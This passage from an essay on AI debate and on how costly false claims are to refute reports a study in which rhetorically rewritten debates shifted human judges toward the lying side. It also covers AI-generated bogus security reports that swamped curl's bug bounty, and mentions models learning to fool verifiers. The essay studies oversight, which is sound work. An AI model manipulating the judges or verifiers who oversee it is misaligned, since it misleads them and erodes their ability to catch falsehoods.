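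Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If judges would otherwise be right 70 per cent of the time, a shift of that size towards the liar would lower their accuracy to about 61 per cent. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

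The average may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues first tested each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if it moved at least one of them in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. However, a debater in training could also learn what works on its judge.

Unlike knowledge of a secret factor, this advantage isn't exclusive to the liar, because an honest debater can use the same techniques. If both sides use them equally well, the effects might roughly cancel, but the judge would still have to read a longer and more confusing debate.

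### False reports to curl

Software projects that ask strangers to report security flaws provide some of the few practical figures for both sides' effort. curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. In 2019 the project began paying a bounty for reports of genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, according to *Death by a thousand slops* by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025).

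By then, about 20 per cent of the reports were what Stenberg called AI slop, and only about 5 per cent of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine. Many of the rest were also bad, but he couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had written them. Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent at least half an hour on every report, and sometimes up to three hours, for a total of between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote, and some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl.

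A language model could write such a report in seconds, according to Hackaday's *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due to AI Slop* (2026). If we allow half a minute, including the time to type a request, refuting a report took 180 to 1,440 times as long as making it. This isn't a ratio of computation, because it compares a machine's time with people's time, but it is the ratio the developers faced in practice.

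The bounty made the gap worse. The average award was about $1,100, so if one in a thousand machine-written reports had been right, senders would have earned about a dollar per report on average. Stenberg considered charging a fee that the project would return for proper reports. A $10 fee would have turned that gain into an average loss of about $9, but he thought charging people was hostile for an open project, and the project had no system for handling the payments.

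He tried other measures first, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form that asked whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that the project decided to end the bounty in January 2026, after seven reports arrived within 16 hours.

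Stenberg thinks many of the people who sent these reports sincerely believed they were helping. If so, they differed from someone who plants a puzzle, because they had no secret that made the work easier for them than for the developers. Each report also claims that there is an input that makes curl misbehave. A claim that curl contains a flaw somewhere would be almost impossible to refute, but a report that names a function and describes an attack limits the code the developers have to examine, and they can demand a working example. Checking the example still takes time, since it might crash only the reporter's own test program.

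The burden of handling reports continued after the bounty ended. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that in May 2026 reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, at more than one a day. But most were no longer nonsense. Willison (2026), who quotes the post, describes a flood of credible reports of problems people had found with AI. In his weekly email of 18 April, Stenberg said the team had six confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. It had briefly counted a seventh before deciding it was an ordinary bug.

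We can't tell how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty and how much from better models. Either way, the team had more work than before, because true reports take time to check too. A large part of the time spent on false reports was therefore time that checking any report would take. If the developers could have checked true reports in a minute with a reliable test, they could have dismissed most false ones just as quickly.

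### How these gaps compare with factoring

The curl ratio is large, but cryptographers would consider it tiny. In the earlier table of factoring claims, the maker uses 36 single-digit multiplications to multiply two primes of about 100,000. A refuter who tries every odd number in the range has 10,000 candidates, or about 280 for each of the maker's multiplications, which is within the range of the curl ratios. With primes of about ten billion, the refuter has more than eight million candidates per multiplication.

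Nothing in the curl records suggests that false reports work like this. A report twice as long might take twice as long to read, or perhaps four times as long if the developers have to check how its parts fit together. The gap might grow faster for the physics arguments, but nobody has measured it. In the prover-verifier games, learning to fool the verifier tended to become harder as training went on.

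Researchers would have to vary the length of the argument to find out whether a gap grows. They could ask debaters to build flawed arguments with 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps, and time both the debaters building them and fresh experts looking for the flaws. If both times double whenever the length doubles, the ratio of search time to building time is constant. If the search time quadruples while the building time doubles, the ratio grows in proportion to the length, which is still polynomial. If the gap is super-polynomial, the search time would grow by a larger and larger factor with each doubling. The experiment might still not show which kind of gap exists, because over such a short range a quasi-polynomial gap like the one for planted cliques can look much like a polynomial one.

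Another limitation of records from practice is that they include only the falsehoods that somebody exposed. Stenberg's team could count a report as false only after working out what was wrong with it or deciding that the attack didn't work. A false claim as hard to refute as one about the factors of a 2048-bit number would probably appear in such records as true or unresolved, if it appeared at all.
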